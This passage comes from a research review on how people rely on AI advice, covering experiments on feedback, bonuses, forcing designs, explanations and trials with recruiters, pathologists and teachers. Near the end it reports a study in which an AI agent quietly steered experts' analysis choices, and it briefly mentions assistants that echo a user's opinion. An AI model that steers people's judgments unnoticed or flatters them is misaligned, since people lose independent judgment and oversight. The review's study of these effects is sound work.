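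Kong and colleagues had scored the two models at 88.4% and 78.7% in cases where they gave a worker a definite recommendation. The analyses used different subsets of the data, but the gap between Llama's two scores is large enough to suggest that it did better in conversation than on a standalone test. If so, the workers' questions improved its answers. Riedl and Weidmann count that improvement toward the pair's performance, while Kong and colleagues count it toward the AI's. A firm deciding whether to keep an employee in the process should test the AI as it would run without that employee, with any prompts the software would supply.

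Riedl and Weidmann also examined older data in which 1,621 people saw fixed advice with an explanation and couldn't discuss it. On average, people with the advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Yet on every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Most invoice software gives this kind of fixed advice. A company could therefore see higher average accuracy when clerks use the software, even though they make more errors on the invoices it gets wrong than they would working alone.

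### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents did nearly all of the update. One, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records and kept 2,403. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the papers it could find, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A third agent, running on a model from a different company, checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

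Finding no errors in a sample of 30 papers is still compatible with errors in almost one in ten papers overall. Comparing two models' answers also does little to reveal mistakes that both make. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits, including checks of the labels used for the findings on explanations and division of labour.

There is some evidence that such errors matter. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of studies in under an hour, a task that would have taken a human coder more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable and was consistently below that of human coders, though these models were older than the ones used for the update. Macnamara also warns that researchers who check an AI's extractions may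 themselves show automation bias. Reassuringly, the 2024 review, which people did by hand, reached the same two conclusions.

### Experiments that gave people no chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the negative average partly reflects how researchers design experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical study, people did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition.

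Studies with feedback had somewhat higher synergy, mainly when the AI also explained its answers. In studies with explanations, the synergy score was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn whether to believe it.

The positive figure is uncertain. It comes from 24 effects, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, while the negative figure comes from 148 effects and has an interval of −0.48 to −0.11. More importantly, none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The comparison is across studies with different tasks and people, so it doesn't show that feedback caused the improvement. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each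 of the other study features one at a time, but only an experiment that varies feedback could settle whether it was the cause.

Even if they are right, the experiments without feedback may be a fair model of many offices, because clerks get no feedback on most invoices. The negative average is more relevant to those clerks unless the company audits quickly.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, also object that participants often couldn't have known what the best decision was. They imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. When participants follow wrong predictions, the researchers conclude that they over-rely on AI. But even a perfectly rational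 participant couldn't have worked out the chance of a delay from that information.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so in only some conditions. Cabrera's study has a related problem, since participants were told that an AI was 90% accurate when it was right on 73% of the cases they saw.

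They also want researchers to judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. Accepting a recommendation from a very accurate AI can be sensible even if the recommendation turns out wrong, just as taking an umbrella can be sensible on a day that stays dry. The usual measure of over-reliance still counts accepting it as a failure.

This weakens the claim that people in these experiments were biased, but it affects the pooled scores much less. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomized experiment can show that access to AI changed people's accuracy, whatever participants knew. A manager can use that result to estimate how many errors to expect, but it doesn't show that the remedy is to correct people's attitudes. Employees may just need to know how often the software is wrong, and on which cases.

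### Business forecasts

Companies that forecast demand have long records of people changing a computer's recommendation. Software predicts next month's sales of a product, a planner adjusts the figure, and the actual sales show whether the adjustment made the forecast more accurate. These records usually can't show augmentation, because nobody writes down what the planner would have predicted without the software.

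Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually improved it, especially when the cut was large, while raising it was more likely to make it worse. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacks, such as news of a promotion. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

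An earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that planners' adjustments raised average accuracy in three of four supply-chain companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, and small ones often reduced it. Planners probably make large changes for a specific reason, but may make small ones with little reason. A firm could test that by requiring a written reason for every change and comparing the results.

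These records also suggest that feedback alone doesn't guarantee good overrides, since planners eventually learn what sold. However, sales vary partly by chance, so a bad adjustment may still turn out well.

People have less to learn from when they forecast rarer events. The University of Michigan paper *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of two ventures would raise more money. The best people picked correctly in three of five comparisons, and the best AI model in nearly four of five. Combining human and AI judgments gave worse results than the AI alone. This is one study of one kind of prediction, but it fits the pattern in the pooled experiments where AI outperformed people.

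### When the person has to stay

A negative synergy score means that the better side alone would have scored higher than the two together on the experiment's measure. When the better side is the AI, the score seems to favor removing the person, though a manager may be unable to do so because the law or a contract requires human approval, or because the AI can't do the whole job.

The manager's choice is then between a person with AI and a person without it, which is the comparison the augmentation score measures. In the 2024 review, that score was 0.74 where the AI was the better side, even though synergy there was −0.54. So the case for giving people AI if they must stay is strongest in the same experiments where the case for removing them is strongest. In the hotel task, a company that had to keep its reviewers would gain 14 points by giving them the AI. It would still score four points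 lower than the AI alone, at least until it found a better way to combine the two.

The pooled results measure only average performance. A referee of the 2024 review objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that organizations keep people in high-stakes work because they worry about rare errors and unusual cases, which an average score misses. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and wrote in the published paper that people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

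If paying a fake invoice costs $20,000 and rejecting a genuine one costs $100, as before, a clerk who stops one fake that the software would have paid saves the company $10,000 even after wrongly rejecting 100 genuine invoices. The clerk and the software together would make 99 more errors than the software alone, so their synergy on accuracy would be negative. If the manager responded by telling the clerk to override the software less, the clerk might no longer stop the fake, which would lose the company more than it saved by accepting the genuine invoices.

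## Experiments that change incentives, timing, explanations or the AI's manner

Making clerks more suspicious of the software raises both the correction rate c and the false-override rate d, so a firm has to judge any remedy by its effect on both.

In one experiment, an AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants decided whether to override it. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted job-related words such as "research", and others saw ones that highlighted gendered words such as "he" and "she". The second group suspected gender bias and overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*.

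Other attempts to improve people's use of advice have also had mixed results. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, five found that it made them worse at this, and six found no clear effect.

### Paying people to solve cases themselves

Holstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 people to test their proposed bonus for independent work. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to a new screen, which didn't show the AI's answer, to choose a category themselves.

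The researchers divided participants into three groups of 60 and set the maximum pay at £1.80 in each group. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The static-bonus group earned 3p for a right answer and another 3p if they had chosen to solve the case. The dynamic-bonus group also earned 3p for a right answer, but their bonus was 6p and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

| Result | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
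|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The static bonus was easy to game. It paid for any right answer entered on the second screen, even one that matched the AI's, so a participant who agreed with the AI could click "solve", enter the same answer from memory and earn 6p instead of 3p. Some of the matching answers were probably honest, but participants also admitted to doing this for the money. This gaming helps explain why accuracy rose on the photographs where the AI usually does better, even though direct acceptance of its answers there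 fell from 73% to 30%.

A firm could close this loophole by paying the bonus only for right answers that differ from the AI's, but clerks would then have a reason to reject some advice they believed was probably right. With the same 3p reward and 3p bonus, a clerk choosing between two answers would earn more on average by overriding the AI whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

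The dynamic bonus looks better because accuracy rose both where people usually beat the AI and where the AI usually beats people, which suggests a higher c and a lower d. But the evidence is weak. The overall gain of one percentage point is 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group, a difference would normally need to be about 0.36 standard deviations to rule out chance. Holstein and colleagues report the overall gain as highly significant, but their test statistic is about ten times what these figures imply, possibly because of how they weighted participants. Even the seven-point gain where people usually beat the AI is only 0.25 standard deviations. However, the changes in how often people directly accepted the AI's answer are far too large to be chance.

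The dynamic bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. A firm would also need to know in advance which cases should carry the bonus, which requires an AI whose stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Making people answer first, wait or ask

A firm can also change when the advice appears, without changing pay. The software can hide its recommendation until the employee has answered, delay it, or show it only on request. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses interrupt quick judgments.

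Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) established the approach for AI advice and found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a firm can't assume they will work equally well for all its clerks.

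Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test of three forcing designs with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing designs may be least effective for the people who most need them.

Reducing over-reliance doesn't guarantee better decisions, because people who commit to an answer may then defend it against good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles alone, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They had learned beforehand that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but they would probably have done much better by accepting every AI answer. When they disagreed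 with the AI and it was right, they ended up with the right answer only 65% of the time. The least confident students switched to the AI's answer in 82% of disagreements, and the most confident in 36%.

Every student answered first, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first made them stubborn. But the ChatBench workers and Logg's participants also answered first and gave advice too little weight. Answering first may therefore raise both c and d, which could reduce errors when the software is weak and add errors when it is accurate.

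Making people request advice seems to offer little protection. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, most participants asked for the advice, and accuracy fell sharply whether they had to request it or saw it automatically.

A more targeted option is to require people to answer a question about the AI's reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts. The AI first showed a plan of the steps it would take. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

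The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both it and the "what if" question brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than asking one. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a firm that polled its staff to choose a safeguard might have picked the weaker one. When a clerk reviews an invoice, the software could ask what its recommendation assumes about the delivery, and the clerk could check that assumption against the delivery note.

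### Showing where to look without giving the answer

An AI can also point out that a decision matters without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the two kinds of advice in full games of chess. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments, and in others it only marked those moments as important. Players also played games without AI help.

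Seeing the best move improved that decision most, but once the help stopped, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only a warning thought harder at the critical moment and also played better afterwards. Players did better with either kind of help than without AI. For expert players, the warning alone provided over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, but weaker players gained less from the warning.

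We can learn little about c from this experiment, because the AI's moves were highly accurate. Its main result is about the decisions people make after receiving good advice. Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a disrupted train of thought. But a strong move can also lead to a position that the player doesn't understand. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues argue that recommending the best chess move can lower performance if the player can't follow it up correctly. Invoices rarely depend on one another the way chess moves do, so the clerk would face only the reduced effort and disrupted train of thought.

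For a clerk, such a signal might highlight two changed digits in a bank account number without recommending payment or rejection, so the clerk would still have to decide what the change means. But the clerk might stop looking at anything the software hasn't highlighted, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce a problem. To reduce that risk, the software must rarely miss a serious problem, or the clerk must also check some invoices it hasn't flagged.

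### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

An explanation should let people see when the AI's reasoning is wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a real innovation contest. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, had 228 people screen 48 proposals on health equity. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Some screeners saw a written reason with the recommendation, some saw the recommendation alone, and some worked without AI.

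Screeners followed recommendations based on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when they came with a reason. Giving a reason made no significant difference for objective criteria, where people could check facts. Experts and non-experts behaved similarly. On the objective criteria, screeners who clicked more while examining a recommended rejection were more likely to override it, although they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

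A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. It found that AI recommendations improved decisions with or without explanations, and that explanations added no further benefit. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a still newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but adding a written reason did not. The explanations "suppress productive overrides", meaning that people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. They also led screeners to reject more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

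Experts can misjudge new ideas too, so the panel's judgment is not ground truth. The cost of extra rejections also depends on the business. An innovation fund loses heavily if it rejects its best proposal, but some extra rejections could be worthwhile for a company that loses far more by paying a fake invoice than by rejecting a genuine one.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar effect on tasks with known right answers. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and most also saw a written explanation. The explanations increased agreement with the AI but had no significant effect on accuracy. Agreement with wrong predictions rose at least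 as much as agreement with right ones. So c and d both fell, whereas both rise when people become more suspicious.

Explanations may also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed AI suggestions for staff rotas. When explanations were on the screen, people looked more at the explanation and less at the rota. Their acceptance of the suggestions didn't change significantly, and three participants never noticed the explanations.

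Other explanations do help people tell right advice from wrong. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten. Each group of 20 students saw something different alongside its answer:

| What students saw | c | d | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
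| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanation raised c and lowered d, and students who saw it were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. That is strong evidence of better judgment, though from only 20 people. The paper reports identical test statistics for c and for accuracy, so one is probably an error, but its follow-up tests support the gain in accuracy. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Showing probabilities raised both c and d by 7.5 points, which slightly lowered accuracy because the AI was usually right.

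Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit when 100 other students solved visual puzzles. Explanations may have worked better for the LSAT because a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, while matching a description of shapes to a picture takes effort. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across its five studies with 731 people, as *AI Watchdog* summarizes them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that explanations can reduce over-reliance by making it more worthwhile to check the answer.

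In the effort model, a good explanation makes an answer easier to check, so people check answers they would otherwise have accepted. A useful explanation for an invoice would show the clerk the line on the delivery note that doesn't match it. A paragraph about the supplier's excellent history would make the recommendation more persuasive without giving the clerk anything to check.

Withholding part of an explanation to make people think has had limited success. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when shown a partial solution than when given no explanation, but less still when shown the complete solution. A partial solution may encourage thought, but it also gives people less to check.

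### Uncertainty, tone and one-sided advice

An AI can also state how likely it is to be right. In the visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, while those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%. The students who saw probabilities also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones, 24.2% compared with 15.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups received answers from different models, so the students with probabilities may have faced mistakes that were easier to spot.

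Cohen and colleagues titled the first version of their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and warned that fluent explanations increase reliance on AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they replaced it in August 2026 with a version in which they conclude that no single form of support always works. The LSAT result supports the newer conclusion.

Stated confidence helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may explain why seeing the probabilities didn't help. A firm should check how confident the AI is when it is wrong on the firm's own cases before displaying confidence scores. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing exact scores with a few broad categories, with boundaries chosen to offset people's biases. A clerk might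 see "likely genuine", "uncertain" or "likely fake" instead of a score from 0 to 100. The boundaries would matter because clerks may treat all cases in a category alike.

Bo and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to guide people's reliance on language models, including persistent disclaimers and uncertainty highlighting. According to Marusich and colleagues, the disclaimers tended to improve how people used the models' advice, while other interventions could reduce over-reliance but slowed decisions.

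In Marusich's experiment, GPT-4o wrote explanations in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People agreed with the AI significantly more when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but agreement seemed to level off as the style became more persuasive. They also took longest to respond to the extreme style, perhaps because they found it odd. Each explanation was a single written message, and an assistant that argues back might have more influence.

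Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied an AI agent's influence over a whole piece of work in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with the agent and then recommended a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each with more than one defensible option. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

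This shows a weakness in asking clerks to justify their decisions in writing, although it isn't over-reliance by the usual definition, because neither option was wrong. The reason in the file may come from the software, so a manager who reads it learns little about whether the clerk checked.

An AI could make the best case for both options, but so far this is only a proposal. According to the company blog Okoone, Lane and colleagues suggest that future systems give reasons both to accept and to reject a proposal, and openly invite disagreement. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) similarly proposes that software help people examine the answers they are considering instead of recommending one. These designs might raise c by showing people evidence against a wrong answer. They could also raise d, because an AI can write a convincing case for a bad option, so an experiment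 would have to measure both rates.

Asking for the clerk's view first creates another risk if the AI can see that view. An assistant that tends to agree with its user would repeat the clerk's opinion, and the clerk might take this as independent support. Cohen's participants saw advice that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the results don't measure this risk. A firm can avoid it by having the software record its recommendation before it receives the clerk's answer.

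### Time costs and routine clicks

Having the clerk answer first takes more time than the other remedies, because the clerk has to work through the whole case before seeing the recommendation. If the firm bought the software to save that time, it loses most of the benefit. Delaying the advice adds the same wait to every invoice, including easy ones. A link to the right document may save time, since it replaces a search.

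Suppose a question about assumptions takes 20 seconds and the clerk's time costs $30 an hour. Asking it on 1,000 invoices takes about five and a half hours and costs $167. If an average error costs $100, the question has to prevent about two errors to pay for itself. With software that is 92% accurate, this requires c, the share of wrong recommendations the clerk corrects, to rise by about two percentage points. But if d, the share of correct recommendations the clerk wrongly overrides, also rises by just 0.2 points, the added errors cancel out the gain. With software that makes one mistake per 1,000 invoices, asking the question would lose money even if the clerk caught every mistake.

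It makes more sense to ask only about unusual invoices. If 50 of the 1,000 are unusual, the questions cost about $8, and preventing one $5,000 error would save about 600 times that. The clerk would also see the question less often, which may keep them from answering it out of habit.

People could get into the habit of bypassing any of these designs. Some participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer, so a step meant to make them think became just an extra click. Similarly, a clerk who must answer before seeing the recommendation could enter "approve" on every invoice, then change the answer whenever the software disagrees. The initial answers would look like independent judgments in the record, even though the clerk hadn't assessed any of the invoices.

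These experiments are too short to show how quickly reflexive clicking sets in. Holstein's participants worked for five minutes and most of Marusich's finished within 20, while Safahi saw reflexive clicking develop over long queues of cases. A firm that adds a safeguard should therefore measure c and d again after several months, using planted mistakes and an audit of accepted recommendations. The firm can then see whether the extra step still helps clerks catch more mistakes or only takes up their time.

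## Trials with professionals doing realistic work

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had no special training in the task and at most a few cents at stake. Professionals have skills, habits and reputations, any of which could change how they treat an AI's advice. In several trials, professionals did tasks close to their usual work, and the results conflict. Some gave good advice too little weight, while others let an AI decide for them without realizing it.

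### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The effort model predicts that improving an AI can make a person and the AI less accurate together, because people stop solving cases themselves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters. They were hired through a freelance platform at rates averaging about $40 an hour and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

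Each recruiter read 44 job applications for a software engineering post and decided whom to interview, judging only the candidates' maths ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They learned the right answer after each of the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not after the other 32.

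The main results cover those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below are the average for recruiters without an AI plus the estimated effect of each AI.

| AI the recruiter had | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
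| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* says that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one, and calls this result "clear and striking". The gap in the share of right decisions is one percentage point. If the two AIs had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52).

The evidence for a real difference comes from Dell'Acqua's other main measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 10. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. But recruiters can score higher without making more right decisions if they are surer of the right ones or less sure of the wrong ones, which wouldn't help a company that interviews whoever they pick.

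Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters lowered their scores by following the better AI more often. This estimate assumes the two AIs affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed them, but the AIs also differed in how often they were right.

The evidence that recruiters checked less is mixed too. Those with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other groups, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But those with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks didn't differ significantly between the groups. Those with the worse AI may have spent the extra seconds thinking about the same information.

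### What a sleeping recruiter would have scored

A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have got about 85% right, while the recruiters who stayed attentive got 74%. Collins (2024) makes this objection in *Human-AI collaboration* and concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Even the recruiters whose AI was always right, and who knew it was right more than 99% of the time, wrongly overrode about 15% of its recommendations.

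The formulas for estimating c and d from an audit imply that recruiters corrected about 52% of the better AI's mistakes (c) but spoiled about 22% of its right answers (d). For recruiters to match an AI that is 85% accurate, c has to be 5.7 times d, and here it was only 2.4 times d. So the main problem in this trial was under-reliance, although the paper's title suggests over-reliance.

The same formulas imply that recruiters corrected about 95% of the worse AI's mistakes, which is strange because recruiters working alone got only 72% of applications right. A recruiter who ignored this AI, and whose mistakes were unrelated to its own, would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, but these recruiters followed it only 53% of the time. They may have deliberately contradicted it, or the trial may have counted "following" more strictly than agreement. Either way, the 53% is poor evidence that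 recruiters were choosing carefully when to override the AI.

The trial's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from the effect of how Dell'Acqua described it. Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". A firm might get the same extra ten seconds of attention by describing a good AI more modestly. The task also left recruiters little to contribute, since they saw only part of each application and had to ignore everything except maths. They might add more in ordinary hiring, for example by phoning a former employer.

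### Consultants using GPT-4 in 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a better-known trial with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. Some consultants did tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. The rest worked on a business case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The case included a spreadsheet that seemed to contain the answer and interview notes that showed the spreadsheet was misleading.

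On the tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%, according to *Who the Agent Rewards*. On the business case, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, but access to AI lowered that share by 19 percentage points.

The researchers chose a case that would make the AI fail, so the 19-point loss measures how much harm a wrong answer can do, but not how often consultants would get one. The gains and losses also can't be combined, because the gains are in ratings of quality and the losses are in the share of right answers.

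The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what AI can do. GPT-4 answered questions in a chat window, while the agents of 2026 open the files, write the code and run the analysis. A case that requires comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes is no longer at the limit of their abilities. Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, found that the agent was taking on more complex and more valuable work as models improved. People still decided what to build but left the implementation to the agent.

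The consultants might still react to a wrong answer the way they did with GPT-4, even though newer models have replaced it. In 2023, a firm could at least warn its staff about the kinds of task that GPT-4 handled badly. Such warnings are harder to write as the remaining mistakes become rarer and more scattered.

### Pathologists and radiologists

In medicine, researchers can compare what a professional decides alone with what the same person decides after seeing an AI's answer. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate shown to them. In both sessions, they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

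The experts were more accurate with the AI, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong AI estimate. Few other trials measure over-reliance in this strict sense so directly. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

The 7% is a share of all cases, but experts can over-rely on the AI only when it is wrong and they would have been right. If that was true of 10 cases in 100, the experts followed the AI's wrong advice in 70% of them, whereas if it was true of 30, they did so in about 23%. We therefore can't infer much from the 7% about how well these experts would catch the mistakes of a more or less accurate AI.

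Time pressure left estimates further from the truth when these reversals happened, but it didn't make the reversals more common. The experts also relied more on the AI when they had less time. A company that sets its reviewers a tight quota could miss this effect if it counted wrong decisions without measuring how far off they were.

The trial's weakness is that everyone worked alone first and with the AI second. Experts sometimes judge the same image differently the second time, so some of the reversals might have happened without any AI. Practice could also explain part of the gain in accuracy. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much. An earlier paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports the same experiment, so its 7% figure doesn't confirm the later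 paper's.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number just seen. But they cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally sensible, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, these experts used the advice better than most people do.

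Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions or background information about the patient. On average, the background information made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not. The researchers found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

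The second mistake is the correlation neglect in Kong and colleagues' model, in which distrusting the AI can partly make up for counting the same evidence twice. Among these radiologists, the two mistakes together still cancelled out the AI's average benefit, though the AI could have helped on some scans and hurt on others.

The result shows that having competent staff doesn't guarantee that an AI will help a company. Telling staff to be more careful could backfire, since these radiologists already gave the AI less weight than they should have.

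### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

In the trials so far, the AI's advice could change people's decisions because of what it contained or because it came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the source. They showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They independently varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

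Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a trial in which more than 1,300 teachers from Greece reviewed scores labelled as coming from either an AI or a colleague. They corrected lenient scores about equally often under both labels. They were less likely to correct scores that were too harsh if they thought an AI had given them, and the unfairness to the student that remained after review was 22% greater. For example, if a harsh score from a colleague left a student 5 marks short after review, the same score with an AI label would have left the student about 6.1 marks short.

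*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these teachers' stated distrust didn't carry over into their corrections. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit. The experiment shows the difference in behaviour, but the explanation is still a guess.

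If invoice clerks react in the same way, they will tend to let wrong rejections stand, which is by far the cheaper mistake at the costs used earlier. In grading, and perhaps in hiring or lending, the person being judged bears the harm of an unduly harsh decision, and the company may never find out.

The main weakness is that every score the teachers reviewed was wrong, so the experiment can show that the label reduced corrections but not whether it also stopped teachers from changing correct scores. If it did both, the label could make review more accurate when the AI is usually right. The 22% also comes from comparing an AI with a colleague, so it doesn't show how the teachers would have marked the work without seeing a score.

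### Analysts whose agent had a random preference

Many business decisions have no right answer, unlike questions about tumour cells or maths scores. A procurement director who chooses between two good suppliers may never learn whether the other would have been better. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

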